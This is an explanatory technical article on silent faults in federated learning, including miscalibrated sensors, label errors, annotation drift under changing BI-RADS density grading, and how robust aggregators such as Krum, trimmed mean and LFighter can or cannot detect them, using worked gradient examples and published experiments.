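# Silent data corruption and label drift in distributed training

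## Distributed training and its silent faults

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or client, uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model should change. A server collects these proposed changes, called updates, and combines them into a shared model. The clients may be processors in one building, hospitals in different countries or several million phones. When privacy or law keeps the data with their owners, and clients send only their updates, the arrangement is called federated learning.

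The server therefore has to accept much of what it receives without verifying it. Suppose a hospital's X-ray detector produces images that are too bright, or its radiologists have changed how they grade images. The hospital's software runs correctly and its update arrives on time, but the shared model gets slightly worse. Silent corruption means any fault like this, which changes what the model learns while every program involved reports success.

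*Federated Learning for Breast Density Classification* (Roth, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes seven clinical institutions that jointly trained a model this way to grade mammograms by density, the share of the breast that is glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat. Density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on the image. Radiologists grade it on a four-step scale from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS): (a) fatty, (b) scattered, (c) heterogeneously dense and (d) extremely dense.

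### One training round

A round begins when the server picks the clients that will take part and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually with stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The client then sends back the change in the weights. The server averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model, and starts the next round. In the mammography project, each institution made one pass through its images per round, and the server waited for all seven. The 300 rounds took about 36 hours.

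The standard averaging rule is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. Let client k hold nₖ of the n training examples, and let wₖ be the model it ends up with after its local training. When every client takes part, the new shared model is

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

If each client takes only one gradient step on all its data, with gradient gₖ and step size η, the rule reduces to

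w_new = w_old − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

which is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. That is the reason for weighting by nₖ. In practice clients take many local steps before reporting, so the match with pooled training is only approximate, but McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication as a result.

The factor nₖ/n depends only on how many examples a client has, not on whether they are correct. The seven institutions held 99,550 training images in total, with 44,115 at the largest and 4,021 at the smallest. Weighting by image count would give the largest 44% of the average and the smallest 4%, so a grading mistake at the largest site would have eleven times the weight of one at the smallest. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the problems a deployed system must handle, but put them outside the scope of their work.

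### Who can look at the data

How hard it is to find a silent fault depends heavily on who is allowed to inspect the data and whether the same client ever returns. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, compares three settings on these and other points.

| Setting | Typical number of clients | Who can inspect the training data | How often a client returns |
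|---|---|---|---|
| Datacentre | 1 to 1,000 | The operator; any client can read any part | Potentially every round, under a known identity |
| Cross-silo (a few organisations) | 2 to 100 | Each organisation, its own data only | Potentially every round, under a known identity |
| Cross-device (phones, sensors) | Up to 10 billion | Only the device that holds them | Probably once per model, with no identifier |

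In a datacentre, an engineer who distrusts an update can inspect the batch behind it and rerun the step on another machine. When a server coordinates training across seven hospitals, the engineer cannot see the batch, but can compare each hospital's updates from month to month and call someone there who can look at the images. Both checks are mostly impossible when training runs on phones, because each round samples a new set of devices, 5% or more of them drop out before finishing, and nobody can clean the data. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so the engineer cannot inspect individual updates either.

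Organisations may cooperate less than the hospital case suggests. In *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, Brunner and Montuoro (2024) consider competing manufacturers who train a shared defect-prediction model. For them, even the fact that their data have changed is a trade secret, because it may reveal a new product. Such a client may therefore not tell an auditor what changed.

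### An update that passes every check

A server can test an update without seeing the client's data. It can check that the update has one number for each weight in the model and that every number is finite, since a crashed calculation often leaves infinities or "not a number" values. It can compare the update's norm (its length as a vector) with the norms of other clients' updates. It can also check that the client started from the current model, ran the prescribed number of steps and reported in time.

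A well-formed but wrong update passes all four checks. For example, a hospital's export script might swap breast density categories (b) and (c). Every label is still a valid category and the hospital runs the same training program as the others, so its update has the right shape and finite values. The update's norm may well fall within the other hospitals' range. Some labels are now wrong for the breasts they describe, but the server can't detect this because it has access to neither.

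A gross fault can produce an enormous update, which a limit on the norm will catch. But honest clients also differ from one another, which limits how strict any such test can be. Roth and colleagues first trained a separate model at each institution and measured its agreement with radiologists by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The models averaged 0.64 on test images from their own institution and 0.18 on images from the others. Federated training raised these averages only to 0.68 and 0.26. The institutions had different scanners and different mixes of densities, and the researchers deliberately left those differences in place. Such differences between honest clients are called heterogeneity, and with this much of it, an odd-looking update is weak evidence of a fault.

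### Where the faults start

The survey by Avent and colleagues separates accidents from attacks and lists three non-malicious failure modes. In client reporting failures, a device drops out or responds too late. Data pipeline failures are bugs in the code that turns raw records into training examples. Noisy model updates occur when the network, the system's architecture or the client's own data distorts an update.

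Reporting failures are not silent, because the server detects that an expected update is missing. The other two can be silent. Sorting them by origin helps whoever has to fix them, because each origin needs a different repair.

- **Sensor.** A client's camera takes low-resolution pictures and software scales them up to the size the model expects. The file is valid and the detail is missing. This is the survey's own example; a miscalibrated mammography detector, with the wrong gain or offset, belongs here too.
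- **Label.** A user taps "not relevant" on a recommendation by accident, and the tap becomes a training label.
- **Preprocessing code.** A bug inverts the pixels, so that bright tissue becomes dark. Avent and colleagues point out that the server cannot detect this directly, whereas in a datacentre standard data-analysis tools would often find it.
- **Processor.** The data are correct and the arithmetic is not. In an example from *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a report on Facebook's infrastructure, a processor asked for 2 × 3 returns 5 under certain conditions and leaves no trace in the error logs.

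Unlike the other faults, a processor fault shows up when the computation is repeated on a sound machine, which returns the correct result from the same inputs. But repeating the computation on inverted mammograms reproduces the same wrong update to the last digit. Hardware engineers use "silent data corruption" only for the processor fault. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, cites reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba that processors and AI accelerators still produce such errors in production despite extensive validation.

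The survey calls faulty sensors and labels "noisy", a word that fits the accidental tap better than the miscalibrated detector. Errors from accidental taps scatter and partly cancel over many examples, but a wrong gain distorts every image in the same direction, so collecting more images does not help. Avent and colleagues leave open whether federated averaging is inherently robust to small amounts of noise. Even if it is, that would be little evidence that it can handle errors that all point one way.

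Some label problems are hard to call faults. In the mammography project, staff at one institution followed a clinical protocol that required a different labelling practice, so the institution had almost no images in category (b). A model meant to predict density on the common scale still receives misleading evidence from that site.

### Shift and drift

Data also change without anyone making a mistake, and the terms for these changes are confusing, so probability notation helps. Let X be a mammogram and Y the density category recorded for it. P(X) describes which images a hospital produces, P(Y) how common each category is, and P(Y|X) which category a given image receives.

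Suppose the hospital starts inviting younger women for screening. *Assessment of the Breast Density Prevalence in Swiss Women* found that categories (c) and (d) predominated in the younger age groups, while (a) and (b) were more common from about age 65. The hospital will therefore see a larger share of images in categories (c) and (d), but any given image would get the same grade as before. This is **covariate shift**, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not.

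**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the look of the images within each category, stays fixed. For example, the hospital might become a referral centre for women with dense breasts, so that category (c) becomes more common but category (c) mammograms look the same as before. Category proportions can also change under covariate shift, but there P(Y|X) stays fixed instead. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes the two by the direction of causation. A radiologist reads density off the image, so the image causes the label, and the paper calls a change of patients population shift. With biopsy-confirmed cancer, the disease shapes the image, and the paper calls the change prevalence shift, its name for label shift. By that definition, calling a change in density referrals "label shift" is an approximation, though a serviceable one.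 Prevalence shift can be very large. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases were malignant at one hospital, 36 of 78 at another, and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

A miscalibrated detector usually causes something worse than covariate shift, although it looks like covariate shift at first because the images change and the patients do not. If the detector doubles every brightness value, a given pattern of pixels now comes from a different breast than before, and the correct category for that pattern may also have changed. Castro and colleagues use a separate term, acquisition shift, for changes in how the scanner turns anatomy into an image.

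**Concept drift** is a change over time in P(Y|X), so the same image now goes with a different category. Brunner and Montuoro use the term this way. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses it for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, including covariate shift and label shift. Avent and colleagues use it for differences in P(X|Y) between clients, and call differences in P(Y|X) "concept shift".

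**Annotation drift** is the form of concept drift in which the rule for assigning labels changes but the patients do not. Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, describe such a change in the scale for breast density. The 2003 edition defined its categories by percentage, with 25–50% glandular tissue in category 2, the forerunner of (b). The 2013 edition replaced the percentages with a judgment of whether dense tissue might hide a small mass. A breast that is 40% dense, with the dense tissue concentrated in one region, could therefore move from category 2 to category (c) with no change in the breast or the image. The 2025 edition largely keeps the 2013 categories. Hospitals that adopted the 2013 edition at different times would have sent updates computed from labels assigned under different rules, even though every label was correct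 under the edition in force. Such an update is wrong only relative to a chosen standard, so someone has to choose one before anyone can audit the labels.

People use "label drift" for both label shift and annotation drift, and in the broad sense for any change over time in a client's recorded labels. Label shift, such as a real rise in dense breasts, is information the model should have, while annotation drift, such as a change in the grading rule, should be corrected or at least recorded. Category counts don't reliably distinguish the two. In *Screening mammography*, which covered 54,808 women, one reader gave density code 1 to 34% of examinations and the other to 35%, but they agreed on code 1 for only 28%. About 13% of examinations therefore got code 1 from only one reader. If a hospital replaced the first reader with the second, P(Y) would hardly change, but P(Y|X) would.

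### Honest faults, attackers and the Byzantine model

A client with a bad detector runs the training program it was given on data its staff believe to be sound, and they would probably help find the fault if asked. An attacker, unlike such a client, wants a particular result and can adapt to defences. Avent and colleagues distinguish attackers who can tamper only with a client's data (data poisoning) from attackers who can write the update themselves (model update poisoning). An attacker who can write updates can send any update that data poisoning could produce.

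The Byzantine model, which comes from distributed computing, assumes the worst case, in which a faulty client may send anything, including updates built to resemble honest ones in size and spread. Much of the research on defending distributed training uses this model. That seems reassuring for anyone worried about detectors, because a defence that holds against arbitrary updates also holds against the narrow set that a miscalibrated scanner can produce. Brunner and Montuoro liken shifts in a client's data to inadvertent data poisoning, and the survey likewise treats corrupted data as a mild form of attack.

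Avent and colleagues warn that Byzantine guarantees may hold only under assumptions that real learning problems often fail to meet, and that differences between clients' data undermine the usual assumptions. They also suggest that the Byzantine model may be too strong for data poisoning, and that a defence designed only for bad data could do better. The same seems true for accidental faults. Byzantine guarantees also generally limit how many clients may be faulty, typically to fewer than half. Independent breakdowns will usually stay within that limit, but a faulty software release sent to every scanner of one make, or a new edition of a grading manual, may affect more clients than the limit allows.

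## How a sensor or label fault enters an update

A wrong reading or label reaches the server only after the client has turned it into a gradient. How much the fault changes that gradient depends on how far training has progressed, so the same broken sensor can produce an odd update in one round and a normal one in another. Even a model with a single weight shows this.

### A wrong gain

Suppose ten monitoring stations of equal size train a model together. At each station, x is how far a pollutant stands above or below its usual level, and y is the resulting rise or fall in asthma visits. The true relation is y = 2x, in units that make the average of x², written E[x²], equal to 1. The model predicts wx, so training should arrive at w = 2. With half the squared error as the loss, an honest client's gradient is

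E[(wx − 2x) · x] = w − 2

One station's sensor has a gain of 1.2 and records 1.2x when the true level is x. Its asthma counts are correct. It runs the same program as the others and gets

E[(1.2wx − 2x) · 1.2x] = 1.44w − 2.4

The 1.44 arises because the gain enters the update twice, through the prediction and through the reading that multiplies the error.

At w = 0, where training starts, nine clients compute a gradient of −2 and the faulty one computes −2.4. All ten push the weight up, and a 20% difference in size is unremarkable among clients with different data. The gap closes as w rises. At about w = 0.91 both formulas give −1.09, so in that round the faulty update is identical to the honest ones. The gradients then separate again, and at w = 2 the honest ones are 0 while the faulty one is 0.48, which pulls the weight back down.

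Training settles where the ten gradients sum to zero:

9(w − 2) + (1.44w − 2.4) = 0, so w = 20.4 / 10.44 ≈ 1.954

The model's predictions are now 2.3% too small for the nine stations with working sensors. They are 17% too large for the faulty station, because the model multiplies that station's inflated readings by 1.954. A model trained only on the faulty station's data would have reached w = 2/1.2 ≈ 1.667, which is the right weight for that sensor.

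A sensor that reads 20% low causes a smaller error than one that reads 20% high. With the low readings, the client's gradient is 0.64w − 1.6 and the pooled weight is 2.033, an error of 0.033, compared with 0.046 for the high readings. Inflated readings make the gradient change faster with w, so the client affects the average more than its number of examples would suggest.

These figures assume one gradient step per round. If each client instead trained to its own best weight before reporting, the server would average nine weights of 2 and one of 1.667 and get 1.967. Federated averaging with a moderate number of local steps gives a result between the two, so local training changes the size of the error a little but doesn't remove it.

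### Offsets and faulty targets

An offset adds a constant to every reading. Let the faulty sensor record x + 0.5, and let x average zero, as a deviation from the usual level should. The gradient becomes

E[(w(x + 0.5) − 2x) · (x + 0.5)] = 1.25w − 2

At w = 0, this exactly equals the fault-free gradient. The prediction doesn't depend on the reading yet, and the extra 0.5 multiplies errors that average to zero, so the fault doesn't affect the first update.

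The sensor may also supply the quantity the model has to predict. If a station's y values are 20% too high and its x values are correct, its gradient is w − 2.4. The table compares the cases when one client in ten is faulty.

| Client | Gradient | At w = 0 | At w = 2 | Best weight alone | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | w − 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input reads 1.2x | 1.44w − 2.4 | −2.4 | 0.48 | 1.667 | 1.954 |
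| Input reads x + 0.5 | 1.25w − 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.951 |
| Target reads 1.2y | w − 2.4 | −2.4 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2.04 |

A gain error produces the same first gradient whether it is in the input or the target, but near the end of training the two errors push the weight in opposite directions. An auditor who had kept only the first round's updates could not tell which instrument was faulty.

Most models also have an intercept, a constant c added to the prediction. When the station with the offset trains alone, the intercept cancels the offset exactly, with w = 2 and c = −1. The shared model can't do this because the other nine stations need c = 0. The pooled solution is a compromise, w ≈ 1.956 and c ≈ −0.098, which gives those nine stations a small constant error in addition to the error from the wrong slope.

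In some pipelines, each client subtracts its own mean from its readings and divides by its own standard deviation. This removes a constant gain or offset. It also removes any real difference in pollution between stations, and it doesn't help if the gain changes partway through the data.

The same happens in a neural network. The gradient for the first layer is a product of the input and an error signal propagated back from the output, so a faulty input again affects both factors. A faulty label changes the error signal at the output, and backpropagation carries that change through every layer.

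### Wrong labels

In logistic regression the model outputs a probability p that an example belongs to class 1, and the recorded label y is 1 or 0. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for one example is

(p − y) · x

A wrong label changes the coefficient p − y by exactly 1, so it can shift the gradient by at most the length of x, but the shift from a wrong sensor gain has no such limit.

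Now let a client flip each label at random with probability e. A true 1 stays 1 with probability 1 − e, and a true 0 becomes 1 with probability e, so the expected recorded label is

(1 − e)y + e(1 − y) = e + (1 − 2e)y

If an example has y = 1 and the model scores it at p = 0.8, the coefficient with clean labels is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. With a flip rate of e = 0.1, the expected label is 0.9 and the expected coefficient is −0.1, so the update keeps the right direction but is half as large. Once p exceeds 0.9, the direction reverses, and further training on such examples pulls p back down to 0.9. Random flips therefore make the model underconfident, but they tend not to change which class it predicts as long as e is below one half.

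Systematically mislabeling one class as another can change a model's predictions where random flips at the same rate would not. Suppose a hospital grades mammograms as dense (1) or not dense (0), and its staff record 30% of dense cases as not dense but never make the opposite mistake. Many images are ambiguous, so let q be the true probability that an image of a given kind counts as dense, and let e be the error rate. The recorded frequency of "dense" is then (1 − e)q with one-way errors and e + (1 − 2e)q with random flips. For q = 0.6 and e = 0.3, one-way errors give 0.42 and random flips give 0.54. A model that learns these frequencies accurately will still call the image dense after random flips, but not after one-way errors. At a one-way rate of 30%, the model's classification changes from dense to not dense for every image with q between 0.5 and about 0.71.

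One-way errors also distort the intercept more than random flips do. When half the cases are dense, random flips add as many false 1s as they remove true 1s, so the errors cancel in the intercept's gradient. One-way errors all have the same sign in that gradient, so they accumulate.

Other clients can dilute these errors if they see the same kinds of images. If one hospital in ten has the 30% one-way error and all ten see similar patients, the pooled error rate is 3%, and only images with q between 0.5 and about 0.515 change predicted class. But if that hospital is the only one with a certain scanner, or the only one that screens younger women, no other client contributes correct labels for those images, and their error rate stays at 30%.

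### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Averaging is meant to reduce errors that differ from client to client. If each of K clients adds an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ to its update, the sum of the errors has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so the average error has variance σ²/K and standard deviation σ/√K. With 100 clients and σ = 1, that standard deviation is 0.1.

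If each client's update has an independent, zero-mean error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 clients and 0.01 with 10,000. A firmware release that shifts every client's update by 0.3 shifts the average by 0.3, however many clients there are. If only 40 of 100 clients installed the release, the average shifts by 0.12, which is still larger than the 0.1 from independent errors.

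Averaging reduces independent errors less when clients hold unequal amounts of data. If seven hospitals held equal numbers of images, averaging would reduce these errors to 1/√7, or 0.38, of their original size. In the mammography project, the largest hospital held 44% of the images, so with weighting by image count, that hospital's error alone would keep the combined error to at least 0.44 of the original size.

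The assumption that errors in the updates have mean zero can hold for wrong target values, which enter the gradient linearly, but it generally fails for wrong inputs, because they enter squared. Suppose every station's sensor has its own gain, and the gains average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average squared gain is 1.04, so the pooled weight settles at 2/1.04 ≈ 1.923 however many stations take part. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. In this example it does more harm than the single station with a gain of 1.2.

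Argo, an international programme of autonomous floats that measure ocean temperature and salinity, is a large real case of a shared sensor fault. Wong's *Argo salinity* describes how, after 2015, an unusually large number of the floats' sensors began to drift towards readings that were too salty. A comparison of five data products that included Argo data found a spurious rise in global mean salinity over the same period. Pooling many floats did not remove the error because so many of their sensors drifted in the same direction. *Subtropical gyre expansion causes Southern Ocean salinification contrary to freshening predictions* calls this kind of drift the primary source of systematic bias in Argo's salinity records. Specialists correct the records, but the corrected data typically appear 12 to 18 months after collection. A model trained on the raw readings in the meantime would have learned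 the drift.

### How far real sensors drift

The gain of 1.2 in the example is mild for a cheap air sensor. PurpleAir monitors, which measure fine particles (PM2.5) with a laser, cost under $300 and form a network of more than 35,000 units. In *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments*, Sylvester, Hauenstein and Shakya (2026) placed them on a roof near Philadelphia beside a reference instrument that collects particles on a filter for weighing. For 21 new monitors, the uncorrected readings rose 1.60 units for each unit on the reference and were on average 4.7 µg/m³ too high. If one station in ten had a gain of 1.6, the pooled weight in the example above would fall to 1.834, an error of 8% for the other stations.

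Five monitors that had spent about a year outdoors had a slope of 0.75 but still read 3.3 µg/m³ too high on average, so they had both a wrong gain and a positive offset. A nationwide correction formula left the new monitors reading 0.7 µg/m³ too high and the old ones 1.2 µg/m³ too low. The 0.75 is rough, because the test of the old monitors lasted only 11 summer days and a straight line explained just a third of the variation in their readings. The new monitors' figures also include days from the previous summer. Even so, the difference between a slope of 1.60 for the new monitors and 0.75 for the old ones still matters, because a model trained on monitors with one gain would later receive data from the same monitors with another.

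The monitors also agreed with each other much better than they agreed with the reference. After a year, the old monitors' corrected readings had a mean correlation of 0.995 with one another, but the reference accounted for only 57% of the variation in them. If each monitor were a client, comparing clients on the server would not reveal the fault. As in the firmware case, the clients would share the fault, but here it would come from age and a common design instead of a software release.

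Other sensors each drift in their own way. *Not all those who drift are lost* (Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues, 2025) models a sensor's signal as a baseline plus a sensitivity times the true value, which are the offset and gain of the examples above, and allows both to change over time. The researchers kept four dissolved-oxygen sensors in one tank for 17 days and alternately bubbled air and nitrogen through the water, so that the true value swung between saturation and zero. The sensors lost clearly different amounts of sensitivity, and two barely drifted. For the worst sensor, modelling the drift removed over 90% of the squared error left by carrying the last calibration forward. *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?* (2024) reports similarly individual patterns among 18 low-cost carbon dioxide sensors that stood beside a high-accuracy instrument in Switzerland from 2017 to 2019.

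Sensors of the same model can differ even within one room. Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, put one model at five spots in a university laboratory for six months. Its mean carbon monoxide readings were 1.4 to 1.8 times those of the paired reference sensors. The reference sensors were also inexpensive, so the ratios are weak evidence of true accuracy, but they clearly varied over a few metres.

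Drift over months and years ranges from negligible to severe:

- In *Reliable data from low cost ozone sensors in a hierarchical network* (2019), the mean absolute bias of uncorrected sensors rose steadily and reached 6 to 16 parts per billion over seven months.
- *Low-Cost Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring and Sensor Calibration* (2019), a survey, cites an analysis in which readings from metal-oxide gas sensors differed by more than 200% over time. It names wear as the most common cause of drift.
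- *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles*, a meeting report, mentions a study in which the average bias of PurpleAir monitors rose sharply after 3.5 years, with worse results in hot, humid regions.
- *Aerosol Measurement Degradation in Low-Cost Particle Sensors* found some variation in AirU particle sensors over deployments of up to six months, but judged it probably too small to matter in practice.

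These are all environmental sensors, and most are cheap. A hospital detector with regular maintenance probably drifts less, so the numbers don't apply to mammography. They are more relevant where there are many unattended clients.

### How often labels are wrong

Published label error rates depend heavily on which datasets researchers measure. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated learning with wrong labels, uses CIFAR-10-N and CIFAR-100-N, two sets of small photographs labelled by paid online workers. About 40.2% of the labels in each are wrong. The figure is about 39.5% for Clothing1M, a set of a million shop images with labels taken from the surrounding web text. These rates are closer to a worst case than to a typical rate, because the researchers deliberately chose the versions of the CIFAR labels with the most errors.

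Clinical grading gives a lower number, though it is not strictly an error rate. The two mammogram readers described earlier disagreed about density code 1 in 13% of examinations. If there is a right answer, one of them was wrong in each of those examinations.

Jiang and colleagues also compared random flips with regular confusion of one class with another. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients in three different ways, with error rates that rose evenly from 0 at the first client to 40% at the last, and scored the model on correctly labelled test images. Federated averaging reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 60.1, 73.4 and 62.7 under random flips, and 54.3, 76.8 and 63.8 under regular confusion. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, regular confusion did less harm in all three divisions.

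That is consistent with the derivation above. The photographs mostly show one clear object, so q is close to 1, and no client mislabelled more than 40% of a class. The correct label therefore remained the most common one for nearly every kind of image. The harm from one-way errors occurs in borderline cases, which are much more common in breast density assessment than in photographs of cats and lorries.

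### What faulty clients did in experiments

In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) measured how much unreliable clients hurt federated averaging and found less harm than they expected. Their label experiment used wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras around Wellington, New Zealand, sorted into 17 categories. Training ran for 100 rounds, and each client made 10 passes through its data per round. The researchers scored the model by AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

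With 15 correctly labelled clients, AUROC was about 0.90 after the 20th round. It fell to 0.86 when 7 of the 15 had mislabelled data, and was 0.88 when the researchers removed those 7 and trained on the remaining 8. Mislabelling nearly half the clients therefore lowered AUROC by about 0.04, and about half of that drop came from losing those clients' good data, not from the bad labels themselves. The paper doesn't report how the labels were changed or whether the runs were repeated, so a difference of 0.02 is hard to interpret. AUROC also measures only ranking. Both formulas for the recorded frequency rise with q, so wrong labels of either kind can badly distort the probabilities without changing the ranking.

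Huang and colleagues suggest that a low learning rate (the step size η) explains part of the tolerance, because it keeps each local change small. In the one-weight model, a lower rate for all clients only slows training, and the weight still ends at 1.954. A neural network may stop training before its weights settle, so the explanation could hold for their experiment but not for longer training.

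Setting the learning rate too high at a single client multiplies that client's influence. In a test with six correctly labelled clients, the researchers raised one client's rate from the normal 0.0001. AUROC stayed near 0.88 at rates up to 0.004 but never rose above 0.5 at higher rates. A limit on the update norm would probably catch a client whose steps are forty times too large. A smaller error in the rate is harder to detect when combined with bad labels. With five normal clients and one mislabelled client, raising the mislabelled client's rate to 0.001 lowered the final AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 and slowed training.

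The paper also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy falls when a client drops out. Three farm sites trained a weed detector on 60,072, 30,240 and 6,232 samples. Accuracy fell by less than 15% when the largest site missed three quarters of the rounds, and by less than 5% when either of the others did.

None of these experiments involved a faulty sensor. In *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, Li, Funk and colleagues (2024) did corrupt the inputs, and saw much larger drops in accuracy. They distorted every image at 15 of 20 clients, with effects such as blur and altered contrast, and left the labels alone. With similar data at every client, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 78.6% on CIFAR-10, from 94.7% to 67.4% on EuroSAT (satellite images), and from 87.7% to 54.8% on PathMNIST (tissue slides). It fell only from 92.3% to 88.1% on Fashion-MNIST (simple pictures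 of clothes).

The two papers don't conflict, because three quarters of the clients is a much larger share than 7 in 15. But the same kind of corruption caused a drop of 4 points on the clothing task and 33 on the tissue-slide task, so a tolerance measured on one task is a poor guide to another. Li and colleagues also drew their distortions at random from a list. A single miscalibration shared by all 15 clients would have been a different test and, given how shared errors add up, possibly a harder one.

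## What the aggregator can tell from the updates

An update depends on the model the client received, the inputs and labels it recorded, and its training settings, including the random order of the examples, but not on whether the labels are correct. If these are the same for two clients, they send the same update, even if every label is correct at one and a third are wrong at the other. A rule that uses only the updates must therefore treat the two clients alike.

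Two hospitals might help train a model to tell malignant breast masses from benign ones. One treats many women with a rare malignant tumour that looks like a harmless cyst on a mammogram, and biopsies confirm its labels. The other sees ordinary cysts, but a fault in its records system marks them as malignant. Both updates push the model towards calling cyst-like masses malignant. The server should keep the first hospital's update, because the model can't learn about that tumour from any other client, and discard the second's, but it can't tell which is which from the updates alone.

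Real tumours and cysts would look slightly different, so the two updates would also differ slightly, but the server could use that difference only if it already knew what the rare tumour looks like. Tracking each hospital's updates over time doesn't help either. If the unusual patients began to arrive in the same month that the records system broke, both hospitals' updates would change in the same way that month.

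To tell the two hospitals apart, the server needs either evidence from outside the updates, such as a phone call or a test on independently checked examples, or an assumption about what honest updates look like. Robust aggregators, which replace the plain average to limit the influence of outlying updates, rely on an assumption. In nearly all of them, it is that honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble faulty ones, but the aggregators measure resemblance in different ways.

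### How robust aggregators measure likeness

A limit on the norm is the simplest rule. The server rejects or shortens any update longer than some threshold, on the assumption that honest updates have similar lengths. The limit ignores direction, and it has to be loose enough for the large honest updates at the start of training. At the ten monitoring stations, a limit that admits the honest gradients of the first round also admits the much smaller gradient that the station with the wrong gain sends near the end. Centred clipping is a refinement that measures length from a reference point v instead of from zero. With W clients sending updates uₖ, the result is

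v + (1/W) · Σₖ clip(uₖ − v, τ)

where clip shortens any difference longer than τ to exactly τ. It works well only if v is already close to the honest average.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight of the model separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' values for that weight, while the trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both assume that honest values for a weight cluster around the right one. Suppose only one hospital in ten has images of extremely dense breasts. Its update raises the weights that recognise this category, while the other nine updates lower them slightly because those hospitals never see a case. The median falls among the nine lower values, so the model never learns the category.

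Krum compares whole updates. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the server adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number expected to be faulty. With ten clients and one expected fault, each update is compared with seven neighbours. The server then applies only the update with the smallest sum. This assumes that honest clients form the tightest group and that any one of them can represent the rest. A variant, multi-Krum, keeps several updates and averages them. FABA, a related rule, repeatedly discards the update farthest from the current average. Krum, FABA and the trimmed mean all need an estimate of how many clients are faulty, which nobody has for accidental faults.

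Angular tests ignore length and compare directions. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, propose one for "malfunctioning" clients, including honest ones with bad data. The server scales every update to length 1 and finds the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between every pair. A client's density is the inverse of its average distance to all the others:

density(p) = 1 / average over the other clients o of distance(p, o)

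Client p's outlier factor is the average of density(o) / density(p) over the other clients o, so a client far from everyone gets a high score. The server sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between consecutive scores, and discards every client above it.

This removes the need to guess the number of faulty clients. But any list of different scores has a largest gap, so the rule as published removes at least one client in every round, even when all are honest. Konstantin and colleagues also assume that malfunctioning updates are independent. If they are, ASMR could work even with a faulty majority, because the faulty updates would point in scattered directions and the honest minority would still form the densest group. A bad software release sent to six scanners out of ten would break that assumption, since the six updates would be similar and could form the densest group themselves.

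Some defences make the opposite assumption. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar, on the theory that attackers share a goal and honest clients don't. It therefore tends to penalise honest clients with similar data, as Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*.

Jebreel and colleagues argue that most rules compare too much of each update. A label fault changes only a small part of it, and in a large model, honest variation in the other weights hides that change. Their method, later named LFighter, uses only the output layer, where each class has its own unit. Suppose one hospital records breast density category (b) as (c). Its labels train the model to classify images of (b) as (c), while every other hospital's labels train it to classify them as (b). Errors at the other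 units shrink as training proceeds, but the disagreement at the units for (b) and (c) persists. The server picks the two units most likely to be involved, sorts the clients into two clusters by their gradients at those units, and discards the cluster it classifies as bad.

Focusing on two units makes a label fault easier to see, but it doesn't distinguish the hospital with the rare tumour from the one with the broken records system, because both disagree with the other hospitals at the same two units. Jebreel and colleagues also assume that, unless clients hold only one class each, at most half of the clients with images of a class mislabel it. If only one hospital has images in category (b), this means assuming that it doesn't mislabel them.

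### One unusual station and one faulty one

The monitoring stations show what can go wrong with these assumptions. In the earlier example, one station in ten has asthma counts that are 20% too high. The best weight is 2 for each station with correct counts and 2.4 for the faulty one, and the shared weight depends on how the aggregator combines these ten values.

If one of the honest stations instead serves an older population, in which pollution has a stronger effect and the true relation is y = 3x, that station's best weight is 3. The average over the nine honest stations, which the server would compute if it knew which station was faulty, then rises from 2 to 19/9, or about 2.111.

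| Aggregator | Honest stations alike (target 2) | One honest station unusual (target 2.111) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 2 | 2.05 |
| FABA (one removed) | 2 | 2.044 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Krum (one fault expected) | 2 | 2 |

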